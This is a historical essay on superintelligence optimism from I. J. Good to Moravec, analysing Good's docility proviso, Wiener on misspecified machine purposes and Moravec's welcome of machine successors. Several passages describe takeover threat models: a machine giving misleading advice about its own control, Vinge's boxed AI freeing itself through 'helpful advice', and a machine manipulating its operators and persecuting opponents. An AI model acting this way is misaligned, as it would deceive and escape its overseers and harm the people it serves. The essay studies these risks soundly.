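# Superintelligence optimism before Friendly AI, from I. J. Good to the singularitarians

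## What the optimists expected, and what was known before 1965

A superintelligence is a machine far cleverer than any human at every kind of intellectual work. Between 1959 and about 2003, a few writers argued that people would soon build one, and that its arrival would be the best event in history, or at least one to welcome. The British statistician I. J. Good was the first. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge followed in the 1980s and 1990s. After them came a circle of technology enthusiasts who called themselves Extropians, including the young Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky at first thought a superintelligence would need no guidance, but by 2001 he had made its benevolence towards people, which he called Friendliness, the precondition for everything else.

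### The step past human level

The forecast has two stages. Somebody builds a machine about as capable as a person, and a short time later there are machines far more capable than people. One can easily accept the first stage and doubt the second, because if reaching human level takes decades of work, it isn't clear why going far beyond it should be quick.

The main argument is that designing machines is itself intellectual work. As long as people do it, progress depends on human brains, which stay much the same from one generation to the next. Once a machine can do it as well as the engineers, every improvement in the machine also improves the designer of the next one. Good gave this runaway process its usual name, the intelligence explosion, in 1965, but he had the idea earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research report for IBM, Good (1959) expected an "explosion"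 as soon as a good enough machine, costing perhaps 100 million dollars, went to work on designing a better one.

Whether machines that design their own successors would cause an intelligence explosion depends on how much more intelligence they gain by applying the intelligence they have to the problem. Suppose the first such machine needs two years to design its successor, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The design times are then 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, which add up to 4, so any number of generations fits within four years unless physical limits stop the series sooner. But if each improvement is also twice as hard to find as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, every generation takes two years, and nothing sudden happens. Yudkowsky, in the much later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated this as a question about the growth rate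 of "cognitive reinvestment" and called it an open problem.

Good did not measure that return. He had other reasons for expecting a short transition, and *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives the most vivid one. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the lower levels of intelligence. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but adding a small percentage to that cost would be enough for a baby Newton, or better. On this view, human level is not a natural stopping point. Good also expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons.

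In the 1959 report, Good also argued that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near some critical size. If so, he thought, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. The mathematician John von Neumann had said something similar about automata that build other automata. In a 1949 lecture quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he described a critical size below which each automaton can produce only simpler ones, and above which the process can become "explosive". Good concluded that work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

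These are guesses by analogy, and the lizard argument in particular relies on a loose inference from how long evolution took to how hard the engineering would be. Good's dates were loose guesses too. In 1959 he allowed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a really useful artificial brain, and in 1962 he named 1978. He did take objections seriously. He wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling and that a brain with too many neurons might be as unmanageable as an oversized business, though he thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. An editor of the 1962 volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might resist even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time, and that human scientists might get clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language.

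Another objection was economic. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that nobody should bother to build a machine only as clever as a person, because having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical by itself, but thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion it would lead to, which would make it worth its price. By the end of the decade the idea had reached a mass readership. Arthur C. Clarke (1968), in *The Mind of the Machine*, told Playboy readers to expect a "chain reaction" of self-improvement, with computer generations only a few months long. He quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, who found it unreasonable to think that machines could come close to human intelligence "and then stop".

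### That it will come, and that it will be good

None of this shows whether the explosion would be good. The prediction that superintelligence will come is a forecast about technology, and it is a further claim that the machines will then act well and that people will gain by it. Design times could halve whether the machines cure diseases or kill their makers. It is easy to confuse the two claims, partly because a machine that can solve any problem sounds like one that will solve ours. Good kept them separate in 1959. He thought that the explosion would "clearly" occur, and in the next sentence he left open whether it would end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

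Conditional optimism is the view that superintelligence will be good if a stated condition holds, but may be disastrous otherwise. Good set such a condition in 1965 when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine (his term for a superintelligence) must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Unconditional optimism is the view that superintelligence will be good, or that people should welcome it, whatever anyone does about its goals. Some unconditional optimists expect the machines to treat people well, and evidence that people would suffer counts against that view. The same evidence may do little to change the minds of those who welcome the machines as worthy heirs of humanity.

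Four questions help distinguish one case from another: what the writer promises, what must hold for the promise to come true, who will make sure it holds, and what follows if it fails. Readers can easily miss that an essay on the future of machines leaves the third question unanswered, which matters because a condition that nobody works to meet is little more than a hope.

### Butler and Turing on machines in charge

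The English author Samuel Butler described the danger long before the optimists' later critics did. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The letter applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler saw machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to man took the place of natural selection. He wrote that humans were making their own successors and would in time be the inferior race. The tone is mock-solemn, and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

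The letter makes an optimistic case as well as a warning, and the four questions fit that case well. Butler promises that people will live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, treated kindly and probably better off than in their wild state. This depends on the machines continuing to need people to feed them, repair them and bring their young into the world, but Butler gives nobody the job of making sure that they do. He also admits that the machines may eventually develop "reproductive organs", because human interest lies that way, and that machinery already helps to make machinery. He does not work out what would follow if the dependence ended. Instead he calls for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. A machine that designs its own successors, as in Good's explosion, would no longer need people in the way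 Butler's promise of kind treatment requires.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, took up the theme in two radio talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, he said that a machine that could think might come to outdo people at it, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, the human species would still feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but said this danger was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He declined to offer the usual comfort that some human trait would always be beyond a machine's ability to imitate.

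He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser). Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people should expect the machines to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He was again forecasting a wait of unknown length and then a quick overtaking, eight years before Good's report, but he promised no benefits from it.

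### Wiener on the purpose put into the machine

Butler and Turing worried about who would hold power. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), saw a different problem that mattered more in the later debate. He described it in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, a year after the lecture on which Good's IBM report was based. The journal Science published Wiener's lecture in May 1960.

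Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that learning machines already escape the fully effective control of their makers. He was answering the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put in, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a program for checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program adds up factors such as the value of its pieces and their mobility, each with a numerical weight, and plays the move with the highest total. The learning version also goes over the record of past play between games and works out which weights go best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using weights that no human had chosen, though it was still clumsy in the endgame.

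Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it is doing it, and criticism is useless by then. Similarly, a driver who is able to stop the car will still hit the wall if he reacts too slowly. Wiener also compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. In the same way, people might have a working switch but not know when to use it until too late. This largely answers Turing's suggestion about turning off the power.

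After discussing the machine's speed, Wiener asked what it would be doing while nobody could intervene. He drew on old stories in which magic grants exactly what someone asked for. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water, and it keeps going until it nearly drowns him. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment for his son's death in a factory. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory instructed to maximise output, which might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

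His gravest example was a learning machine that controls the button in a nuclear war, which he thought quite likely to exist one day. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. The programmers would have to use a war game with rules that define victory. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Because the fault lies in the scoring, a better learner would only exploit it more thoroughly.

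Wiener concluded that when people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, they need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want and not just something that resembles it. Disaster requires both a wrong purpose and a machine that people can't stop in time, because if they can stop it, they can correct the purpose before it does much harm, and if the purpose is right, they have no need to stop it. A superintelligence would make both failures more likely to be fatal, but the argument doesn't require one. Wiener expected that the human brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, and the bottle factory has no ambition, no will of its own and not much intelligence.

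Wiener also doubted that obedience could be the remedy. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together"; many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. This is the weaker part of the article, since the Greeks had wishes of their own before they were enslaved, and a machine need not. Still, it is a problem for anyone who hopes, as Good soon would, for a machine that is both docile and more intelligent than any person. Wiener offered no method for getting the purpose right. He asked for the full use of imagination, and he rejected as naive the assumption that the faster we rush to employ new powers, the better.

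Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in Science that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from those by the programmer's rules. This has some force against Butler, but it doesn't answer Wiener, in whose example the bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instruction to the letter. Turing had in effect met the objection in 1951, when he argued that a machine does only what people order it to do, but that people need not know what the consequences of their orders will be.

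The fear had reached the business press by October 1964. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in Fortune, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Optimists writing after that date could not claim that nobody had raised it.

### The texts, 1959 to 2003

Joy's essay in this list is a warning, which the optimists had to answer.

- **1959:** Good, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, from a lecture of December 1958.
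- **1962:** Good, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*.
- **1965:** Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.
- **1970:** Good, *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers*.
- **1988:** Moravec, *Mind Children*.
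- **1993:** Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*.
- **1996:** Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity*, the start of his early writings.
- **2000:** Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.
- **2001:** Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*.
- **2003:** Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

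## I. J. Good's condition and his later doubts

Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War. He later wrote about machines smarter than people for almost forty years. His view of the intelligence explosion changed little, but he kept revising his account of what would make it turn out well, and in old age he suspected that it would turn out badly.

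### The aim of serving people

Most of the 1959 IBM report reviews the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was promoting at the time. Good describes the explosion on the last page before the references. Once machines are designing better machines, he wrote, people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to them and no longer need to work. He thought that whether this leads to Utopia or to extermination depends on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

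In a few lines Good had promised that machines would end labour and solve every technical problem if they were given the right aim, and had warned that everyone would die if they were not. He didn't say who would give them that aim, but his condition concerned the machines' goals rather than human power over them. Yudkowsky's 2001 concept of Friendliness follows it in that respect.

Good had no method for giving a machine an aim, and the body of his report suggests why one is hard to find. He defined learning as using experience to improve a procedure for pursuing an aim, which takes the aim for granted. The training method in the report is reinforcement, in which the experimenter strengthens the parts of the network that produce "what the experimenter regards as a satisfactory response". A machine trained this way learns to satisfy the experimenter. This serves human beings only as long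 as the experimenter can tell which responses really serve them, and Good expected machines to become far cleverer than any experimenter. He even suggested that an automaton might reward itself, without the experimenter's involvement, whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences.

### One oracle under the United Nations

By 1962 Good had shortened the condition to two words, writing that "properly 'motivated'" machines could make useful political and economic suggestions. They would need to make such suggestions because their own existence would create problems. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient low-grade robots they designed would put people out of work. The robots would take their orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines. Good didn't mention that this would let whoever controlled the main machines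 control the robots too.

Good considered the objection that machines can't be motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. He answered that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. The missile is a fair reply, since it shows that something without feelings can pursue a target, but it doesn't show that a machine would be motivated "properly". A missile will follow the wrong target as accurately as the right one, and Wiener had the same worry about the purpose put into the machine.

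Good also considered a selfish machine. Surprisingly, he worried that it might not wish to design a better machine that would replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He treated selfishness as a possible obstacle to the intelligence explosion, and his remedy was to give the selfish machine more intelligence. This was deliberate, since he repeated the point in 1965, only a couple of sentences after setting his famous condition.

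Good's political arrangements are equally trusting. He wanted the world to have, sooner or later, only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the machines need not clash. They could hold a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. His 1962 scheme therefore names a guardian but relies on the machines to unite under it. The tone is playful ("Oracles of the world unite!"), and it would be unfair to read the scheme as a worked-out plan.

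Good's date of 1978 appears to be the central value of the earlier forecast, stated without its range. Counted from the December 1958 lecture, that range was about 1972 to 1988. If machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, Good thought the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women of genius, who might then find a way past it.

### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* fills more than fifty pages of a volume of *Advances in Computers*, most of them about memory, meaning and assemblies of neurons. But Good opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Two pages later he gave his argument for an intelligence explosion.

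1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. People will therefore never need to invent anything after the first such machine, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

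The third step follows from the first two almost by definition. The fourth needs more support, and Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for it, because a machine that could design a better one might not do so, and the gains might shrink with each generation.

The fifth step moves from what machines will do to what people will need. People can stop inventing only if the machines go on inventing on their behalf. If the machines worked for some other purpose, the first one might still be the last human invention, but only because people could no longer make another. Good's conclusion therefore depends on the condition he attached at the end of the sentence.

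The definition requires a machine far above human level, but the argument doesn't explain how anyone would build one. Good filled this gap with a guess about cost. If engineers could build a machine with ordinary human attainments, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He had suggested something similar in 1962, when he compared a baby with a baby Newton.

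Good gave little support for his opening sentence. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, names the nuclear arms race, pollution and war as the dangers. He also suggests that Good, having seen computing machines help defeat Germany, would naturally look to a cleverer one in the next emergency. This is conjecture, but it is reasonable, since Good later associated the sentence with the Cold War. Bostrom later argued more carefully for building superintelligence early, saying it could help against other threats to human existence.

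### A million Keyneses

Good wanted to know how much an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, because it would cost so much. Simulating all the neurons of a brain at ten dollars each might cost 100 billion dollars. He cited a writer named Carter, who estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought the machine would be worth far more, and that a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, might not be an extravagant estimate. He doubted that anybody would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, before seeing the machine.

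On these figures the prize is a thousand million times the stake, so the investment would pay on average even if the chance of success were only a little better than one in a thousand million. But Good had said that the machine would be worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain". A bet with such odds is attractive because the most one can lose is the stake, and that no longer holds if the machine may also do harm on the scale of a megakeynes. If a successful machine is equally likely to do a given amount of good or the same amount of harm, its expected value is zero, however large the prize. With a 60% chance of a megakeynes of good and a 40% chance of a megakeynes of harm, the expected value is plus a fifth of a megakeynes, and if those chances are swapped it is minus a fifth. The size of the prize therefore hardly matters until one has some idea of the sign, which depends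 on the proviso.

Good acknowledged that ultraintelligent machines might make the human race redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it was obsolete. He expected such machines to be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved". He granted that this might seem fanciful to some readers but said it was very real and urgent to him.

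### How the proviso went missing

Good was the first person to restate his claim without its condition. In the paper's Conclusions, he wrote that it was more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention man need make, "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'". He added that this would transform society in an unimaginable way, but he didn't mention docility or control. He probably wasn't retracting the condition, since most of the Conclusions summarise the theory of memory and meaning, and the full sentence appears in both the printed chapter and the copies that circulate online.

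Others also cut the proviso from the original sentence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a careful philosophical treatment of the argument, quotes the passage but puts a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make". MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* does the same, which is stranger because Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and it has worked for much of its existence on the problem the missing clause describes. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, an essay for the New Statesman, joins the opening sentence of Good's paper to the definition, changes "ultra-intelligent" to "super-intelligent" in the opening sentence, and also stops before the proviso.

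Barrat complains that writers on the subject almost always leave out Good's condition. He gives no count, so "almost always" is an impression, but the three examples are consistent with it. These authors cited Good for the intelligence explosion and had their own things to say about safety. None of them was hiding the danger. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible outcomes and asks how to improve the chances of a good one, and Gray's whole essay is gloomy. But a reader who knows Good only from the shortened quotation will mistake him for an unconditional optimist.

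Chalmers also slightly overstates Good's forecast. He reports that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but Good wrote only that this was more likely than not.

### What the proviso asks for

Good's 1965 condition was in some ways weaker than his 1959 one. He had earlier wanted the machines to aim to serve people, but now he required only that one machine be docile enough to tell people something.

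Good applied the requirement only to the first ultraintelligent machine. Yet in the introduction to the same paper he had written that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and had asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" A method for controlling the first machine might not work on later machines, which would run on principles that no human had foreseen. The first machine could solve this problem by supplying a method general enough to cover its successors, or by building successors as docile as itself, but Good mentioned neither possibility. He also didn't discuss the possibility that somebody else might build a second machine independently, although he had worried about rival machines three years earlier.

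He also left the method of control to the machine. Under his plan, nobody would know how to control it until it existed, and Good didn't ask anyone to find out. People would only have to ask the machine, understand its answer and carry it out. Giving the machine the job of meeting the condition in 1965 was a step back from giving it to the United Nations, because the machine is what people need to control. Good's wording reflects this change, since in 1959 somebody had to give the machines an aim, while in 1965 he treated docility as a property the machine would either have or lack.

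The paper contains hints of how a machine might become docile. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. This method makes children docile in front of their parents, but Good didn't discuss whether it would make a vastly more intelligent machine answer truthfully on the one subject that affected its freedom.

### Whether the condition is circular

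One objection is that Good relies on the machine to supply the method of control, but people need that method because they can't otherwise count on the machine to do what they want. Its advice is useful only if it is honest, and a machine with purposes of its own would have more reason to mislead people about control than about any other subject. People would have to know that the machine is honest before they could rely on its advice, since a dishonest machine would also give convincing advice, and knowing this would already solve a large part of the problem. Muehlhauser quotes a related point from Vinge, who in 1993 imagined a confined superintelligence whose "helpful advice" would incidentally set it free.

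Good claimed only that things would go well if the machine was docile, not that it would be docile, so his argument wasn't strictly circular. But the objection calls into question how useful his condition is. If a machine docile enough to meet it is already under people's control, the condition means little more than that the machine will be controllable if it is controllable.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that Good asked for a weaker trait than the one people eventually need. His proviso requires only that the machine answer a limited set of questions truthfully for as long as it takes to ask them, whereas lasting control has to cover everything the machine and its successors do for as long as they run. A machine might meet Good's requirement and still be dangerous to leave in charge of anything, perhaps because its aims are slightly wrong in a way that shows up only when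 it has real power, or because its docility would wear away after several rounds of redesign. People who reach such a machine early can use its temporary good behaviour to get more lasting control. On this reading the proviso describes a first step, and using a small amount of control to obtain more is not circular.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Mathematicians can verify a proof that none of them could have discovered. If people could check part of the machine's advice in this way, they would not need to accept that part on trust.

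The reply has limits. A scheme for controlling a superintelligence is much harder to check than a proof, because the test that matters comes when the machine is strong enough to resist. Good also expected a very short transition, which is a problem because the machine has to behave well until people have understood its advice and acted on it. If it keeps improving itself in the meantime, it may no longer be docile by the time they finish. So the proviso has real content only if the machine is honest before it is safe, stays honest for long enough, and gives advice that people can at least partly check.

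### Multiplying the chances

A small calculation shows how much Good's condition demands. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the first machine has a 70% chance of being docile enough to answer honestly, that an honest machine's advice has an 80% chance of being sound, and that people have a 60% chance of following sound advice in time. The chance that all three things happen is

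0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336,

or about one in three, although each of them was more likely than not. Even at 90% apiece the product is only 73%.

On the harsh assumption that humanity dies out if any of the three fails, building the machine improves the odds only if humanity's chance of surviving without it is below 34%. Building it therefore makes sense for somebody who thinks nuclear war is nearly certain, but not for somebody who gives humanity a 90% chance. A milder assumption is that humanity has a 25% chance of surviving a failure. The overall chance with the machine, and therefore the threshold, then rises to 0.336 + 0.664 × 0.25, or about 50%.

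Good's opening sentence also contains the word "early", which needs a separate argument. Suppose that ten more years of work would raise the chance of docility from 70% to 80%. On the harsh assumption, the product rises from 0.336 to 0.384. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction during those ten years is below 12.5%, since 0.384 × 0.875 = 0.336. One could therefore agree with Good that survival depends on the machine and still want to build it later.

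### Safeguards and the power switch, 1970

Five years after the proviso, Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and he proposed that people form an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he argued that even a small chance of an early arrival was worth discussing because the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad". He said he raised the matter mainly because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. In terms of the calculation above, the association would try to raise the first number before anyone had to rely on it.

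Good also explained why a power switch would not be enough. Wiener had argued that people might not know when to use one, and Good added that a switch is only as reliable as the people who control it. A machine whose advice people follow could influence who its operators were and how content they were with their jobs, and could later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", "if possible, just as we should with politicians".

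This fits poorly with what he had written before. In 1962 Good counted the machine's political suggestions among its main benefits, and in 1965 he relied on its advice for keeping it under control. By 1970 he thought a machine might escape control through the advice it gave. He had returned to his 1959 position, that the machine's aims matter most, but now he had an argument for it. He still had no method, and "if possible" suggests that he knew it.

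In the same paper, Good considered what would happen if machines took over and people died out. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing that the society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but apparently to no purpose, because nobody would be there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, this would be "only a zombie world". Good valued such a world at zero. He ranked it above many human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he thought those societies had negative value.

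The arithmetic is right if one accepts the values, but the comparison makes the zombie world look better than it should. Extinction would also end societies with a value above zero, and prevent any better ones that might have followed. Compared with those, a value of zero is a very large loss. The judgement also depends on the machines having no experiences, which Good had declined to assume in 1962 and 1965. If they can be happy or suffer, a world of machines could be worth a great deal or far less than nothing.

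### Asking the machine about ethics, 1982

In 1982 Good returned to the idea of consulting the machine, this time on a harder question, the problems of philosophy. In lines that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that these problems were nowhere near solution after 2,500 years, and he asked whether people must solve them before they can design an adequate ethical machine. One approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

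The plan has the same structure as the proviso, and the same objection applies more strongly. The machine has to be trustworthy enough to report what it finds about ethics before anyone can make it ethical. People could try out parts of a method of control, but they have no agreed test for an answer in moral philosophy, which is why the problems have lasted for 2,500 years. They might find a true answer monstrous or a false one very persuasive. Good's wording was cautious, though, and the alternative he was trying to avoid is also unattractive, because requiring philosophers to agree before anyone builds the machine would mean that nobody ever builds it.

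This is the least documented of Good's published views. Muehlhauser quotes three sentences and gives the year, but his reference list doesn't include the work they come from.

### From "survival" to "extinction", 1998

Good's last change of mind was private. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good, then 82, its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He submitted one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After his death, his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, who published part of it.

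In it Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and described it as his words during the Cold War. He wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition meant that "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He added that he thought people were lemmings.

Good complained here that rival countries will not hold back, whatever the machine is like. He did not claim that a docile machine is impossible. In the illustrative calculation, the countries' failure to hold back lowers the chance that people follow good advice in time and removes the option of waiting ten years to improve the odds. It also undoes his 1962 hope that American and Russian machines would settle the rivalry by joining together.

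Barrat, who says he had always grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, overstates the change by calling it a U-turn. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959, an uncertain sign in 1965 and executions in 1970. He had long thought that either outcome was possible, and in 1998 he moved towards the bad one, though he used the word "suspects" to show that he wasn't sure. Gray explains the change differently, writing that Good expected the machines to amend their own programming until they escaped human control. That worry is sensible, but the lines that Gray and Barrat quote contain only the point about competition.

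Everything known about the note comes from Barrat's copy. Barrat is not always reliable on detail. For example, he dates IBM's request that Good assess the perceptron to 1960, but IBM had printed the resulting report in June 1959. But he explains how he got the document and quotes it directly, and its two sentences from the 1965 paper match the original. There is no good reason to doubt that Good wrote the note, though a few lines in a playful biography are weak evidence of how firmly he held the view. As far as the record shows, Good never published a correction to the paper, and the three-page reprint that Virginia Tech, his university, issued in 2005 still began with the word "survival".

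## Hans Moravec and machines as humanity's children

In 1998, Good wrote that he suspected machines would bring extinction. That year the roboticist Hans Moravec was finishing a book in which he expected much the same takeover and welcomed it. Moravec became director of the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. He set out his view in *Mind Children* (1988), *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999), and several articles in between. In *Mind Children*, he looked forward to humanity being "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

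### Forty years of faster computers

Moravec was confident that such machines would arrive because he thought the main obstacle was computing power, which was growing steadily. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a machine would need a billion computations a second to do the retina's job. He extrapolated from this to ten trillion a second for the whole brain. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) equated that to the power of about a million personal computers. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every 20 years, so he expected a millionfold improvement to take 40 years and a personal computer to match the brain in the 2030s. Vinge relied on the same estimate.

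Moravec had changed his forecast before. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash programme might succeed in ten years. In 1988 he expected a humanlike computer costing ten thousand dollars in 40 years, and in 1998 he expected one costing a thousand dollars in another 40. He thought his timescale was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run. In an exchange between Robin Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked for the argument that computing power was what held the field back. If the field instead lacked knowledge that people had to encode, faster computers would not produce the machines on schedule. This objection affects the predicted date more than the case for welcoming the machines.

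### Very little choice

In lines from *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines merely as clever as people would have enormous competitive advantages over them. He asked why anyone should then "rush headlong" towards such machines, and answered that there is "very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later something will arrive that can destroy humanity, such as a deadly virus, a major asteroid, the expansion of the sun, an invasion from the stars or a black hole that swallows the galaxy. A bigger and more diverse culture, he reasoned, can deal with bigger disasters, which are also rarer. A culture that grows rapidly enough therefore has "a finite chance of surviving forever", by which he meant a chance greater than zero.

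The mathematics is sound, as long as the growth really is rapid enough. Suppose that a culture that has stopped growing faces a 10% risk of destruction every century. Its chance of lasting ten centuries is about 35%, its chance of lasting fifty is about half of one per cent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves the risk each century, the chance of surviving every century is

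0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …,

which settles at about 81%. But if the risk falls more slowly, to 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the century), the product still shrinks towards zero, though it takes a very long time.

This is an argument for growth, but it doesn't by itself justify building machines that may replace people, because the machines are themselves an early risk. Somebody who thinks a machine takeover would destroy human culture has to include that risk in the product, where it could easily outweigh everything gained later. Moravec could leave it out because he thought the machines would carry on human culture after the takeover. His argument from survival therefore depends on his argument that the machines are humanity's heirs.

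The argument for urgency is also weak. The sun will not expand dangerously for a very long time, so a culture that must eventually leave the solar system has no need to rush. Of the disasters on the list, the virus is the best reason to hurry, but it is also the one people could do the most about without superhuman machines.

Moravec also thought that competition between people left little choice. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, because each step towards them benefits whoever takes it. When the journalist Charles Platt interviewed him for Wired in 1995, he said that reversing the evolution of technology would be an even bigger disaster: "Most of us would starve" (quoted in Elon University's archive of predictions). That is a good reply to somebody like Butler, who wanted to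 destroy every machine, but not to somebody who would keep existing machines and decline to build cleverer ones. And if intelligent machines really are inevitable, people have to prepare for them whether or not the machines would be a catastrophe.

### Two kinds of inheritance

Moravec's argument that machines are humanity's heirs starts from the claim that humans have two forms of heredity: a biological one carried by DNA, and a cultural one passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. In *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that cultural heredity evolves much faster and already contains the great majority of the information that makes people what they are. It has needed human bodies to carry it until now, but a fully intelligent robot could carry it without them, and could build and improve its own successors. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called this a "genetic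 takeover", in which human DNA "will find itself out of a job".

Easton, the reviewer for the science fiction magazine Analog, stated the missing premise in *The Reference Library* (1999). He explained that for Moravec, robots are the creations of our minds as children are the creations of our bodies. Since our minds are what make us most human, the robots are our children "in the more important sense". Parents generally want their children to outlive and surpass them, and Moravec concluded that people should feel the same way about the machines. In the synopsis of *Robot*, he said it was right to give the machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

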